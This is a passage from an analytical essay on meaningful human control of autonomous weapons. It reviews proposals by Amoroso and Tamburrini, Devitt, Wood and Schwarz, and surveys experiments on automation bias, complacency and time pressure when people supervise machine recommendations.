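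Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, try to fix this. They belong to the same committee as Sharkey and keep the five levels almost unchanged, but they stop looking for one standard that fits every weapon. In their view a person has three jobs: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, to be accountable for what it does, and to ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules, which set the level according to the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works.

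Under these rules, approval (Level 3) would be enough for a target commanders had chosen in advance, because the operator would only have to confirm that nothing important had changed. It could also be enough on the high seas or in a desert without civilians, where the operator would check for wounded or surrendering people. A veto (Level 4) would be acceptable only for purely defensive systems that protect inhabited sites or vehicles from shells and rockets. A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is harder to predict, which would favour Levels 1 and 2. The farm truck is an unplanned target in an inhabited area, so the default would apply to it.

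Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out Level 5, but they do not class every self-guided weapon as Level 5. If an operator picks out a line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, they class this as Level 1 because the human has chosen the targets. They object to Brimstone, a British missile, when it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn on the map. An early version worked only this way. It did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

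Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme fits existing practice better than Sharkey's, and it explains why a veto might be tolerable against a rocket but not against a truck. Its weakest point is the exception for planned targets. To confirm that nothing has changed, an operator has to look for evidence that the display may not show, and Sharkey expects hurried people to fail at this. An operator who sees the warehouse from the plan, correctly labeled, may not ask whether families have moved in since. Amoroso and Tamburrini require training against automation bias, displays that people can interpret, and explanations of the machine's choices, but they concede that the best-performing neural networks of 2019 mostly could not provide such explanations.

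Exceptions could also spread. Bode and Watts argue that decades of air defence have created an unspoken norm among states that a reduced role for the operator is appropriate, and that this norm undercuts the open debate at the UN. This risk is a reason to write the exception narrowly, but it does not show that a crew under missile attack has a better option.

### Deliberating before the attack

A crew with no time to think during an attack may have had months to think beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, agrees with Sharkey that nobody can speed up reflective reasoning and proposes doing it earlier. Before a mission, a commander would sign an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system, modeled on the advance care directive in which patients set out the treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

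To prepare the directive, the commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast systems so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a submarine drone on a long patrol, so that people stayed alert. The directive would then record the authorised types of mission, the conditions in which the system may operate, the risks the commander accepts, the person responsible for each function and the records the system must keep. The commander who signs it would need to know the system intimately. Devitt presents this as a method to be developed and leaves the specific legal limits to each state.

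Planning of this kind could satisfy much of premise 1 for missile defence, because incoming missiles are fairly regular and a team could decide calmly which speeds, heights and directions justify firing. It would help less with the truck. The team could carefully agree that the weapon may attack fighters who are moving rifles, but the machine would still have to tell rifles from muckrakes at the moment of attack, which is where the mistake occurs. Devitt gives a similar example, in which a sensor reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has only set out cardboard wheels. Sharkey's second condition, the ability to react to changes since the planning, presupposes earlier deliberation and adds a live check. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders mostly accept them for other people.

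Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, goes further and argues that some weapons are permissible without live oversight. Wood distinguishes the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, from the "policy loop", in which people set them, and holds that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. The main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or release it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. They could also limit its range, make it switch off after an hour, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks.

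Wood points out that soldiers already use mines, long-range artillery and missiles that nobody guides after launch. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot be sure that no civilian is inside, but nobody concludes that the soldier lacks control over the grenade. Wood also disputes Sharkey's legal premise, at least if it requires a fresh assessment of each strike, because an "attack" in law can be an operation larger than a single strike. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and understand the weapon's limits, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

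Wood and Sharkey mean different things by control. For Wood, a weapon is under control if it extends its user's will and the user can reasonably foresee what it may do. If the user takes sensible precautions and the weapon still hits a bulldozer, the user was in control and remains responsible. Sharkey wants control to prevent that strike, which requires somebody who can see the bulldozer. Wood's account therefore addresses the worry that nobody would be responsible better than the worry about mistakes. It is most convincing when the targets are ships at sea or tanks in an empty desert, and hardly convincing when they are people, since no radar or seismic sensor can tell whether a person is a fighter.

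Wood largely agrees with Sharkey about targeting software, however. A program that recommends targets may lead people to "offload" their will, because they see its recommendation first and often trust it more than their own judgment. Wood concludes that such software can be a greater moral and legal hazard than a weapon that attacks without supervision, even if a person makes every final choice. This reverses the order of Sharkey's levels, in which approval gives a person more control than full autonomy does. The comparison is a little uneven, because it compares a careful user of autonomous weapons with a careless user of software. A hurried commander could be careless with an autonomous weapon too, for example by copying its settings from the last mission without thinking about the next one.

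### Whether more time would be enough

All these proposals assume that people can judge well if they have enough time and the right information and rules. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts this assumption. Schwarz accepts Sharkey's account of automatic reasoning but adds that technology shapes what its users notice, value and regard as a reasonable choice, so it is not just a neutral tool.

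Schwarz describes three limits on moral judgement. The cognitive limit includes automation bias and the habit of treating a machine as an expert with its own intentions. The epistemic limit arises because software works only with what it can turn into data, in ways that its users cannot follow. Schwarz gives the example of a neural network that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but was really detecting snow behind the animals. An operator may know enough about a commander's background and prejudices to question an order, but rarely knows a program's faults so well. The temporal limit comes partly from having only seconds to decide, and partly from the sense of urgency created by a system designed to predict and recommend the next action.

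Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might overcome some of this. But operators need a stable idea of how the machine behaves, and frequent software updates change its behaviour. Schwarz also fears that people who leave hard moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make such decisions themselves.

If Schwarz is right, Levels 1 and 2 are less safe than Sharkey supposes. An officer whose screen had already marked the truck as a weapons transfer might spend an hour considering how to attack it instead of whether to. Yet human reports also frame decisions. A scout who radios that "armed men" are loading a truck may mislead an officer just as badly, and Schwarz does not show that software is worse. The argument draws mainly on theory and examples, but part of it is testable. If people with plenty of time and access to the original film still accepted a program's mistakes,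 longer veto windows would not be enough, and designers would also have to change what the program shows and when. If time and evidence were enough for people to catch most of the mistakes, Sharkey's emphasis on deliberation would be right, but his rejection of approval would be too sweeping.

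## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation

Sharkey's case against approval rests on the claim that people tend to accept a machine's choice without looking for contrary evidence. Psychologists have tested this claim since the early 1990s in simulated flights and control rooms. Most participants were students, and no lives were at stake. But the experimenters decided in advance when the machine would be wrong, so they could count how many of its mistakes people caught.

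### Missing faults while busy

The first clear evidence of complacency came from a simulated cockpit. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already reported the same comparison with 24 adults.

Each participant had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks, and back up an automatic system that monitored four gauges, all at once. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted off centre. The system usually detected the drift, turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it failed to detect the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the problem and press a key.

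For one group, the system's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%) for half of these people and only nine (56%) for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. The groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, the group with the variable system noticed far more of the faults it missed (over 80% from the fifth ten-minute block onwards), while the group with the constant system continued to overlook many. When the researchers switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

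When the system's reliability was constant, people did about as badly whether it missed two faults in ten minutes or seven. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected constant reliability to matter, because people may form a view of a device when they first use it and then stop revising it, but they were surprised that the error rate made so little difference.

The researchers had told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel while also supervising the automatic system, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. Both groups had the same instructions, so this cannot explain the gap between them. A watch officer is in a similar position when the commander wants the radio answered as well as the tracks checked. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the system's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

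### Mistakes that people make only with help

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had eighty students fly a simple simulator. Half had only their instruments, and the other half also had a computer that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told the aided students that the instruments were always right but the computer could be wrong.

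*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives detailed results. The study used 100 events, such as passing a point on the map or a gauge entering its red zone. The computer handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six.

| Events | Correct responses with the computer | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| **88 that the computer handled correctly** | 83.0 | 71.9 |
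| **6 that it missed** | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| **6 on which its instruction was wrong** | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All 100** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other scores from the total. With no instruction to mislead them, the unaided students made almost no mistakes on those events. The aided students made omission errors on 41% of the events that the computer missed, while the unaided students overlooked 3% of the same events. The aided students also obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions, although a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted every one. Only one aided student obeyed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all of them.

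Skitka and colleagues concluded that the unaided students were better at monitoring. They did better on the events that the computer missed, but the aided students did better over all 100 events. Both results matter for weapons, because a system can reduce the total number of mistakes while its supervisors make some that they would not have made alone.

The aided students also scored almost the same as the computer would have alone. They corrected nearly six of its 12 mistakes but made errors on five of the 88 events it had handled correctly, a net gain of less than one correct response in 100.

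Excessive trust does not explain this well. The aided students thought the computer was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, yet they followed it more than their own estimate justified. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but they reported this feeling after the flights and may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

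### Looking at the right data and missing the contradiction

An operator can also check all the evidence and still accept the wrong answer. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students in Berlin to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the cause and order a repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that proposed a diagnosis, and a fourth group worked without one. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on readings such as a tank level or a valve's flow, each of which appeared for ten seconds.

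The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. This is close to the comparison needed to test Sharkey's premise about approval, and the result supports the premise. The students had no fixed deadline, although a clock was running and the oxygen level was drifting. They also had access to the underlying data, and the experimenters had warned them to check. The aid had helped with ordinary faults, which aided students diagnosed correctly nearly 100% of the time, compared with 91% for the unaided group.

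Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so Sharkey's explanation, that people stop looking, does not fit most of these mistakes. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while the others kept their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they stopped the simulation straight after the critical decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted a wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened everything but could not correctly say what the readings showed. Three of those four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the screen had shown a much lower flow. Only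 one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway, and that student could not clearly explain why.

These numbers are small, but they raise a practical problem because a log of an operator's clicks would make the four inattentive students look as careful as those who caught the mistake. In Sharkey's farmyard example, an officer could open the earlier film, watch the workers clearing dung and still believe it showed rifles.

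One version of the aid only named the fault, another also listed the repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. Students accepted the third aid's diagnoses faster, but the rate of commission errors did not differ reliably between the three. An earlier experiment by other researchers, which Manzey and colleagues describe, found that people checked more when the machine acted by itself unless they vetoed it. The veto window had a fixed length, so approving quickly saved no time. Differences in time pressure and practice between the groups make that result hard to interpret, but it is a reason not to assume that people always give less thought to a veto than to an approval.

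### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of where people direct their attention. When a machine handles one of a person's several tasks, it makes sense for the person to attend more to the others. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person learns that the automated task can do without attention and gives it even less. They may then miss an alarm because they are not watching the gauge, or wrongly accept a recommendation because they do not look at the gauge, or do not take in what it shows, before acting.

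The main rival explanation is that people notice the contrary evidence but give it too little weight because they defer to the computer. Skitka tested this by removing the need to look for evidence. In one study, 70 students imagined being pilots whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students read how often each source was right and chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Similar studies with an overheating car and a nuclear reactor also found no general preference for the computer.

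Those two studies found a preference for doing something. If one source called for an emergency shutdown and the other reported that all was well, people leaned towards the shutdown, whichever source had called for it and even when that source was the less reliable one. They leaned most strongly when doing nothing might release radiation. The same preference might make operators more likely to accept a weapon's recommendation to fire, especially if the alternative is to let a possible missile through. However, Skitka's participants were making hypothetical choices with nothing else to do, so the studies show how people weigh evidence they have already taken in, not how they would behave on watch.

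Taken with the Berlin students, of whom only one in 11 knowingly overruled the contrary data, these results favour an explanation based on attention over one based on deference. Philosophers are still debating the question. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two accounts of the bias, as a mental shortcut and as excessive trust, and the moral question of how deferring to a machine affects a person's autonomy. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent the causes and so lead to ineffective remedies. The objection is fair, because telling operators to trust the machine less will do little for someone who already doubts it but has no attention to spare.

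### Practice, expertise and warnings

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both experts and novices are complacent, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Experiments with pilots support the finding about experts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could consult five other signs of fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

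Manzey and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. An aid that identified where the ice was improved their decisions when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than unaided pilots, even though they could feel through the controls that something did not fit. Wrong advice harmed their decisions more when the aid also recommended what to do.

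Training can reduce some of the errors people make when monitoring automation. Skitka's report describes an experiment in which 144 students, working alone or in pairs, faced six wrong instructions from the automation and six events it failed to flag. Students who had learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error obeyed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Those told only that they must verify every instruction obeyed 3.3, which was not reliably better than ordinary training. Neither adding the word "Verify" to the display nor adding a second crew member helped. None of these measures reduced the number of events students missed. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise report that the training about automation bias reduced commission errors (obeying wrong instructions) but not omission errors (missing events).

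Seeing the aid fail had a larger effect. In the second Berlin experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail (20.4%). It made no significant difference whether the aid gave five or 20 correct diagnoses in between. Trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students kept checking the diagnoses as their trust returned. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group.

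Practice seems to prepare people for a machine's failures only if the machine fails during practice. This agrees with Kahneman and Klein's requirement of prompt, clear feedback, and with De Neys's view that good first answers come from familiarity with the problem. How long the benefit lasts is uncertain, because the students met both failures within a few hours. A Patriot crew might face its first real misclassification months after training.

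### Telling bias from sensible reliance

Following a machine against one's own judgement is not always bias. Suppose a machine correctly classifies vehicles as hostile or civilian 95% of the time, and a person does so 80% of the time. Half of the vehicles are hostile, the machine and the person are each as accurate on hostile vehicles as on civilian ones, and their errors are independent. If the machine classifies a vehicle as hostile and the person thinks it is civilian, there is about an 83% chance that it is hostile.

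If the vehicle is hostile, the machine is right and the person is wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If it is civilian, the machine is wrong and the person is right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The probability that it is hostile is therefore 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04) = 0.19/0.23, or about 83%, so the person should believe the machine.

The decision to fire also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and the two may not be equally bad. If a wrongful killing counts ten times as much as a missed threat, firing has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) and holding fire has an expected loss of p, where p is the probability that the vehicle is hostile. Firing is justified only if p is greater than 10/11, about 91%. At 83%, the operator should believe that the machine is probably right but still hold fire.

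The machine's 95% would be enough to fire without a human opinion, but in this case the person's objection changes the decision. An objection should do so only if the person is accurate enough. If the person is right 60% of the time, the probability that the machine is right despite the objection is 0.38/0.41, or about 93%, and the person should let its classification stand. The break-even accuracy is 19/29, or about 66%. If rushing lowers a supervisor's accuracy below that level, a veto based on their own classification does more harm than good on these assumptions, even with a wrongful killing weighted at ten to one.

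Those assumptions favor the machine. If only one vehicle in ten is hostile, the probability that the disputed vehicle is hostile is about 35%. Even when the person and the machine agree that a vehicle is hostile, the probability is only 89%, still below the threshold. For a ship under missile attack, a missed threat might instead be worse than a wrongful shot. If it were ten times as bad, any probability of a threat above 9% would justify firing.

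Independence between the person and the machine is the assumption most likely to fail. A person who saw the machine's label before forming a view may repeat it, and their agreement then adds nothing to the machine's 95%. Both may also rely on the same faulty sensor, which can make them both wrong.

The experiments with students show both sensible reliance on automation and bias. A student busy with the joystick may have been reasonable to let a computer that was 94% reliable watch the gauges. Obeying the computer when a gauge contradicted it is much harder to defend. The students knew that the gauges were never wrong, so however they weighed the consequences of a mistake, the gauge was the better guide.

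### Why people may check a better machine less well

A check is worth making if the mistakes it is likely to catch justify the time it takes. An officer who reviews 20 proposals a day would encounter about one mistake a day if the machine errs once in 20 proposals, but only about one every 50 working days if it errs once in 1,000. Each day without a mistake makes checking seem less necessary. Improving the machine therefore weakens the reason to check and makes the failures that kept the Berlin students alert less frequent.

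The supervisor's errors can then cancel out the machine's improvement. In the illustration below, people catch 80% of a poor machine's mistakes but only 30% of a better machine's.

| Machine's mistakes in 1,000 proposals | Share that people catch | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 80% | 20 |
| **50** | 30% | 35 |
| **10** | 30% | 7 |

Halving the machine's error rate makes the combined performance of person and machine worse here, while cutting it by nine-tenths makes it better despite the careless checking. Poorer supervision of a better machine is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer the worse machine. Because the machine's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how many errors will get through, poorer supervision is a reason to test the person and the machine together, with real mistakes included.

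Even operators who never lose concentration are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. If a machine errs once in 20 times, its operator should consider it 19 times as likely to be right as wrong before looking at other evidence, and an unusual reading has to be strong enough to overcome those odds. If it errs once in 1,000 times, the odds are 999 to 1, and a sensible operator will attribute most unusual readings to chance or a poor sensor, including some that point to real mistakes by the machine. The operator could catch more of these mistakes by asking for more evidence before acting, as the calculation about firing suggests, but that takes time.

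Laboratory evidence for this paradox is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In the cockpit experiment, where each system's reliability was constant, people did not supervise the better system any worse than the poor one. In Berlin, whether students had seen a failure mattered more than how many successes they had seen. But even the better cockpit system missed two faults every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit performance at reliabilities of 99% or more, but they did not test this. Manzey and colleagues point out that their experiments compressed effects that normally develop over months and years into a few hours.

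Reliability can also fall without anyone noticing. Tan and colleagues call this "silent reliability degradation". Nothing on the display changes, so operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors while carrying on with the task. New camouflage, jamming or a software update could degrade a targeting program in this way. Suppose its error rate rises from 1% to 10%, and an officer who has come to trust it properly examines only ten of every 100 proposals. If the officer would recognise any mistake among those ten, there is still a 35% chance that they contain none and the program looks as good as it did before.

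## Experiments on time pressure

The Berlin students accepted wrong diagnoses even though they had no fixed deadline, so automation bias does not require haste. Sharkey's case against short veto periods depends on the further claim that people defer more to a machine when they have less time to deliberate. Experimenters have tested this by giving some people a few seconds to decide and others longer. Time pressure usually made people less accurate, but it increased their reliance on the machine in only some of the experiments.

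### Replanning a missile strike

Mary Cummings, whose earlier Tomahawk study Sharkey cites, also helped run an experiment on time pressure. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) gave people five minutes to assign Tomahawk missiles to missions, by hand or with an automatic planner. Its plans always met fixed constraints such as warhead type, but were usually not the best available. In the hurried scenario, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who each did both scenarios.

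The odds of calling the planner more often were twice as high in the hurried scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither overall scores nor participants' strategies differed significantly. The researchers measured strategies by counting three sequences of actions that made up about 85% of what participants did on the screen.

This is weak evidence of deference. The hurried scenario required two plans and the other only one, so a participant who always called the planner once per plan would have called it twice as often under pressure. Participants could also call the planner without accepting its plan. The participant with the best score under pressure trusted the planner, called it after the new orders arrived, and then improved its plan by changing a pair of missiles. Several others realised afterwards that they should have called it, but said they had been under too much pressure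 to think straight.

### Drone images and airport luggage

Rice and colleagues reported that people depended more on automation under time pressure in a series of papers that began with *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automatic aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was less reliable.

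Time pressure improved performance by reducing algorithm aversion. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it would have. A missile crew with a very accurate classifier might also do better under time pressure, as long as the classifier stayed accurate.

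Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that time pressure made novices less accurate at searching X-ray images of luggage, but they showed no sign of depending more on an automated aid. The 45 participants looked for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds for each bag. They saw the whole image briefly, then searched it through a small window that they moved with the mouse. For half of the bags, the aid first indicated whether there was a weapon. It was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms. The group with 10 seconds judged 90.4% of the bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for the group with 5 seconds. Overall, participants did slightly better without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

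In 2022 Rieger and Manzey published a similar study that gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Its main finding was that time pressure made decisions less accurate, with or without the aid, when the advice came before people inspected the image themselves. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure reduced accuracy only for people who had no aid. Unlike in Rice's experiments, time pressure never improved overall performance. Later papers have interpreted the study in opposite ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a sign of over-reliance, because participants agreed with many wrong recommendations.

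Rieger and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement with Rice. Rice's deadlines were much tighter, so participants may have had little choice but to follow the aid. The luggage aid was also less accurate than the people using it, so it made sense for them not to rely on it.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that time pressure increases deference to AI. In its experiment, people played a game in which they used a list of rules to choose one of several medicines for each sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half marks for second-best answers, the AI alone would have scored 70%.

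In the larger of two experiments, 316 people played for 20 minutes. Half saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien, which they could overrun. The last two columns show how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| When the AI gave advice | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Followed poor advice, no clocks | Followed poor advice, clocks |
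|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| **Before the person's own answer** | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| **After the person's own answer** | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |
| **A random mix of these** | 73% | 73% | 50% | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, those with clocks followed poor advice much more often than those without. Yet the clocks lowered their score by only 3 points, compared with 15 points for people who had no advice. The AI's advice prevented most of the harm of hurrying, even though people became worse at noticing its mistakes. In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five minutes with clocks and five minutes without. Those who saw the advice first followed poor advice slightly more often with the clocks (56% against 51%), but the difference could have been due to chance.

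However, performance can also drop for reasons other than deference. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about half of the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. They took 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a limit, so they hurried more than they needed to. One participant admitted that, under the time limit, they had relied on the AI and "just went with it".

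If time pressure only made people more deferential, they would accept more wrong advice and more right advice. In Haduong and Smith's statistical model, time pressure was associated with weaker resistance to wrong advice but no clear change in the use of right advice. When the advice came with a written explanation, participants under time pressure were significantly worse at both resisting wrong advice and using right advice. In that condition, time pressure seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than more deferential.

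Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, also measured how well people told good advice from bad. Participants accepted or rejected an automated aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission, and were less accurate when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Showing more of the aid's reasoning helped in general but did not offset the effect of time pressure, perhaps because reading the reasoning also takes time.

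Most participants in these experiments were novices, but Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology specialists, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, a countdown limited the specialists to 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

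Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias when a specialist's estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold without the AI but on the wrong side with the AI's wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (28 percentage points against 19), and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But errors varied so much within each set of 19 that the difference could easily be due to chance.

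The researchers also measured anchoring, the tendency of a person's estimate to move toward a number they have seen. If I is the first estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, the weight of the advice is |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|). A specialist who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% gives it a weight of 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper, reports that the specialists' confidence hardly changed (3.65 out of 5 without pressure, 3.63 with it), even though they relied more on the AI. Some of the increase in weight may come from inconsistency, because the estimates were made two weeks apart and people who estimate less consistently when hurried would also move further from their first answers.

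Only one of these recent experiments involved soldiers deciding whether to attack. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers to play drone operators with 4 or 15 seconds to decide on each strike. In some blocks, an AI gave them advice after they had studied the scenario. Participants attacked in about 60% of the scenarios that set a military gain against a risk to civilians, and the researchers report no effect of the deadline on this rate. Participants felt slightly less responsible with 4 seconds than with 15. The researchers do not report how often the AI was right or how often participants agreed with it, so we cannot tell whether participants deferred to it more under the shorter deadline.

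### What could reconcile the results

Some researchers now treat the effect of time pressure as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026), which presents a measure of how much programmers rely on AI, gave 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 people four hours. The paper argues that a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group, citing "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. But the cited work includes papers by Swaroop, by Haduong and Smith, and by Rosbach, and their findings are more mixed. Three differences between the experiments could explain much of the disagreement.

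The order of advice and judgement seems to matter most. People who see the advice first can adopt it without taking extra time, and it may become their automatic first answer, whereas people who have already worked out an answer can compare the advice with it. In Swaroop's experiment, time pressure increased the use of poor advice by 18 points when the advice came first and by only 8 when it came afterwards. Forming an answer first protects people only partly, since Haduong and Smith's participants did so and still gave in to wrong advice more often under time pressure.

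The time needed to check the advice also matters. Suppose an operator needs 1 second to accept a recommendation, 5 seconds to judge a track unaided, and 9 seconds to check the recommendation properly by finding out what it was based on and comparing that with other evidence.

| Time allowed | What the operator can finish | Likely effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **3 seconds** | Accepting | More, because there is no alternative |
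| **6 seconds** | Accepting or judging alone | More or less, depending on trust |
| **12 seconds** | Accepting, judging alone or checking | Depends on whether the operator bothers to check |

These times are invented, but they show how two deadlines could have opposite effects. Rice's participants may have been like the operator with 3 seconds. The luggage screeners with 5 seconds could still judge most bags correctly on their own, like the operator with 6. If checking takes longer than deciding alone, as it might with a long explanation, a moderate deadline could even lead people to disregard the machine.

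The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time for forming an answer from the time for weighing the AI's suggestion afterwards. The effect of shortening the first period depended on whether the task was spatial reasoning or estimating a count. The second period had a clearer effect, and people followed the AI more when it was longer. They generally kept their first answers and evidently needed time to be persuaded to change them. A deadline that leaves no time to consider the AI's advice can therefore reduce reliance on it, whether the advice is good or bad.

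These explanations fit the results, but researchers proposed most of them after seeing the data. The experiments also differ in the task, the machine's accuracy and the measure of people's dependence on it, and any of these differences could explain part of the disagreement.

### A short deadline or a heavy caseload

Most of these experiments set a deadline for each case. This resembles air defence, where the missile's flight time sets the deadline and a crew cannot use time saved during quieter moments. An officer reviewing a list of targets, by contrast, has a limited total time for many cases and can decide how to divide it. Rosbach and colleagues say that in their field, too, pressure usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown.

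An officer with ten hours to check 600 names could spend 30 seconds on each of 540 and have five and a half minutes for each of the other 60. This could work well if the program's mistakes were mostly among those 60. If the mistakes looked just like the correct entries, the officer would spend most of the extra time on names that were right. With a caseload, unlike a deadline for a single decision, time spent on one name is no longer available for the rest. Deciding in 3 seconds instead of 8 leaves 5 seconds for the next case on a long list, but gains nothing when there is only a single track to judge.

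The alien game came closest to a caseload, because players had to treat as many patients as they could in a session, but each patient also had a countdown. None of the experiments kept the time per case constant and changed only the number of cases, so they provide little evidence about how a long list by itself affects deference. When Swaroop and colleagues removed the clocks, people who had worked under pressure carried on almost as fast as before. Officers who learn to hurry through a list during an intense week might similarly keep the habit when the list gets shorter.

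The planning experiment allowed 90 seconds for a whole plan with many parts, so it does not closely resemble either setting. It is closer to a staff revising its strikes after a change of orders. Air defence crews can face both a deadline and a caseload if several missiles arrive at once.

### What happens when time runs out

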